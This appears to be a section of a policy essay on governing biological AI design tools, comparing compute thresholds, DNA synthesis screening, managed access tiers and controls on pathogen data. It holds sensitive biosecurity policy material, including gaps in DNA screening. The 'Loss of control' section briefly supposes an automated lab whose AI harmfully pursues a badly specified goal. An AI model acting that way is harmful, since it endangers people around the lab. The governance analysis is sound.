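Schuett and colleagues defend compute thresholds for general models only as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold gets a proper risk assessment, which determines whether its developer has further duties. The assessment can clear harmless models that exceed the threshold, but a small, dangerous model that falls below it would not be assessed.

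Compute may still be a useful measure for the largest biological models. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have improved greatly with more parameters and compute. But a model can get better at predicting protein structures without getting better at anything dangerous, and GovAI calls it an "open question" how well compute indicates the risk of biological tools.

The best reply is that this objection applies to only one way of measuring hazard. Carter and Butchello, for example, would sort tools into four risk levels according to how someone could misuse them. A tool would move up if its developers had trained it on new experimental data, if it could produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it worked across many kinds of organism.

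Ranking their examples by compute could almost reverse the order of the levels. A large model trained on a wide variety of proteins or genomes, but never tested in a laboratory, is at level 2. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experimental results is at level 4, though it could be much smaller.

### The burden on academic developers

Frontier rules depend on developers being few and rich. Moulange and colleagues argued that neither condition holds for design tools. Regulators would have to track many laboratories and start-ups, and developers in a strict country could fall behind those in a lenient one. Small groups would also struggle to pay for measures such as strong cybersecurity. Frontier-style duties would therefore be more expensive and less effective for design tools than for chatbots.

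In its response to the US government's questions about chemical and biological models, Rosetta Commons (2025), the research consortium behind RFdiffusion, described a community of hundreds of developers and scientists from more than 100 academic and private laboratories.

Bloomfield and colleagues found that the developers of the larger models were concentrated in fewer countries. Of 59 publications in Epoch AI's database, 83 per cent had an author working in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany, and 58 per cent had one working in the United States. Of the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had an author working there. A few governments could therefore cover most of the largest sequence models. This is much weaker evidence about small tools, since the RAND Europe index lists biological tools of all kinds in 76 countries.

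The burden also depends on how many tools the rules cover and who pays. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach the higher risk levels. They suggest that research funders offer free or cheap hosting to laboratories that control access to their tools, which would shift some of the cost to funders. They also acknowledge that a group with little money and high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even a simple registration system.

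### Control at DNA synthesis

Some scientists would control the step at which a design becomes a physical object:

- A biological design on a computer cannot hurt anyone by itself.
- To make it, someone usually needs synthetic DNA.
- The companies that make the DNA can check every order.
- Governments should therefore concentrate on synthesis and leave the design tools open.

Baker and Church (2024) take essentially this position in *Protein design meets biosecurity*. David Baker directs the institute that developed RFdiffusion, and George Church is a geneticist at Harvard. They wrote that enhanced security "need not threaten information sharing". They want manufacturers to screen and log all synthetic DNA, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). Investigators could decrypt the logs if a new biological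 threat appeared, which might deter people from misusing design software.

Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening of DNA orders but doubt it would be enough. When they wrote in 2024, no country required screening by law, and they noted that skilled people can make DNA without ordering from a company that screens. Chan and colleagues add that a supplier may see only part of a suspicious order, and that laboratories with their own synthesis machines can bypass suppliers. The Microsoft study also showed that how well screening works depends partly on what design tools can do. Even perfect DNA screening would not prevent anyone from making toxic chemicals like those in the drug-discovery experiment.

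Sandbrink also supports screening, as do Moulange and colleagues, so the dispute is about whether governments need anything else. The case for relying on screening alone would be stronger if screening were universal and reliable. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still listed the lack of any binding system to verify screening as a gap.

### Loss of control

According to the British government's 2023 account, loss of control requires abilities that a protein model lacks. This is a good reason not to test such a model for deception or self-copying, but people could still misuse it.

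Chan and colleagues describe one way a specialised system could cause unintended harm. An automated laboratory told to improve some biological property might make something hazardous because its goal was badly specified. They acknowledge that this has not happened in a real laboratory and that the concern comes largely from research on general AI. A general AI agent would often make the decisions in such a laboratory, using a protein model as a tool, so it would make more sense to test the two together.

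### The lack of a clear limit

The Bletchley Declaration's phrase for narrow AI, "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", could describe almost any software. Schuett and colleagues argue that developers need to know whether a rule applies to them before they have to comply with it. Developers could not work this out from a law that used the Bletchley wording. Moulange and colleagues had a similar worry about biological design tools, because nobody had agreed which properties made one "of concern".

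Legislators could write more precise rules, however. Moulange and colleagues pointed to US policy on dual-use research, which they noted was contested. It lists types of experiment that need extra review, whatever technology the scientists use. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief distinguished tools by function. It focused on tools that materially help people design, engineer or optimise something biological, and mostly set aside tools for harmless classification or quality control.

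*Frontier AI Regulation* had the same problem with general models, and governments dealt with it by adding compute thresholds. The Bletchley phrase would make a bad legal test, but a better test could still cover narrow AI.

### A separate regime for specialised models

Many of these objections are to particular frontier rules, and different rules for specialised models could avoid them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions on AI and biology distinguished, much as Sandbrink did, between lower barriers and a higher ceiling of harm. A "one-size-fits-all" approach is harder when both problems are present.

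In 2023, Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures for design tools. The seven they considered most promising were capability tests, ways to report problems, controlled access, checks on users, DNA screening, secure laboratory equipment, and shared infrastructure for hosting models. Licences to train or release high-risk models were on the list but not among those seven. Later proposals have developed several of these ideas and added more detailed controls on training data.

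#### Capability-based assessment

Testing every biological tool would be expensive, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends that experts first use cheaper risk assessments to identify which tools need proper tests. It took a similar approach in its index with RAND Europe.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a legal version in 2024. A US agency would test certain biological models before release, whether or not the government had funded them, and could impose restrictions. The officials would start from a presumption in favour of openness. A model would need a test if it met either of two conditions:

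- its developers used a very large amount of compute, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and a very large amount of biological data
- its developers used less compute but trained it on especially sensitive data that was not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic.

No known biological model comes close to 10²⁶ operations, so at first the condition about sensitive data would alone determine which models had to be tested. This would keep the number of tests small, but it would also exempt a dangerous tool whose developers had used only public data.

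The main weakness is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. Making a pandemic virus to check whether a model can design one would be reckless. Bloomfield and colleagues would use safer substitutes, but these may not predict what happens in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some existing tests by picking up simple patterns, such as the length of a sequence, without having the biological ability being tested. They also found no standard thresholds for deciding when a capability is dangerous enough to justify restrictions.

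#### Managed access

Under managed access, developers let people use a tool only after suitable checks. Carter and Butchello would make the checks depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user wants a full copy or only online access:

| Risk level | Full copy, including weights | Online access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
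| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At level 2, a developer might only check an institutional email address, while at level 4 it would also confirm the project's details. Online access gets lighter checks because the developer keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual use. Online access can also help more scientists use a tool, since they don't need their own powerful computers or much technical skill.

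Some developers already give different users different levels of access. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for the data and AI tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, put even more weight on checking users. They argue that filtering a tool's inputs and outputs works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose three tiers of user checks, inspired by the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Carter and Butchello would combine user checks with monitoring.

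An insider with a respectable job could pass checks on users. These checks also tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over equally legitimate scientists elsewhere, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria and free or cheap access, but flexible criteria take more staff time to apply. Managed access can also do little about tools like RFdiffusion that are already free to download.

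#### Controls on pathogen data

A third approach is to restrict some of the data that developers would need to train a dangerous model. The National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep depending on large datasets (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). A 2025 conference marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Afterwards, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent the harmful use of AI in biology, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

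The most detailed proposal is *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, in which Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biology | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access and a record of use |
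| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Properties of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in secure computing environments. They would bring their software to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. The environments could also stop them from exporting the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

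The controls would cover only new data, because data that is already public can hardly be recalled. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as universities. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. Regulators would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing could save lives.

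An advantage of restricting access to data that could give models dangerous abilities is that nobody has to decide whether a model is narrow or general. A chatbot company and a protein laboratory would need the same permission to use the same data. The restrictions could also make open models safer, since anyone trying to restore a dangerous ability by fine-tuning would find it harder to get the data.

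Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if large models could learn dangerous abilities from ordinary sequences. The secure environments would also be expensive because they would need enough computing power to train AI models. The rules would work in the long run only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopted them.

The levels are also not yet precise enough for a law. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", a vague standard that people apply differently, but they define levels 1 to 4 with the same words. They expect the Board to replace this language with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. In the meantime, some developers are guessing. Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that there was "no expert-backed guidance" on which data posed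 meaningful risks (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

### Disagreements about facts and about cost

Research could settle several of these disputes. A laboratory trial with experts on a harmless task might show how much a design tool helps a skilled group compared with the methods it already has. The similar 2025 trial could not show this because its participants were novices. Researchers could also test whether compute or training data better predicts a dangerous ability by training similar models with and without particular datasets. Tests of DNA screening against redesigned sequences can show how much the screening misses.

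Other disputes are about how much burden and risk to accept. Schuett and colleagues explain that a cautious government will cover more systems and burden some harmless ones, while a permissive one will miss some dangerous ones. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it cannot determine how many harmless tools a government should delay to catch one dangerous one. Two people could agree on how often DNA screening fails and still disagree about whether to restrict design tools as well.

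The burden on universities raises a factual question, how much a safety check costs, and a political one, whether the laboratory, its funder or the taxpayer should pay. Restrictions could also delay useful research. Chan and colleagues point out that the same models help scientists design vaccines and watch for new outbreaks, so a rule that slowed this work too much could make people less safe.
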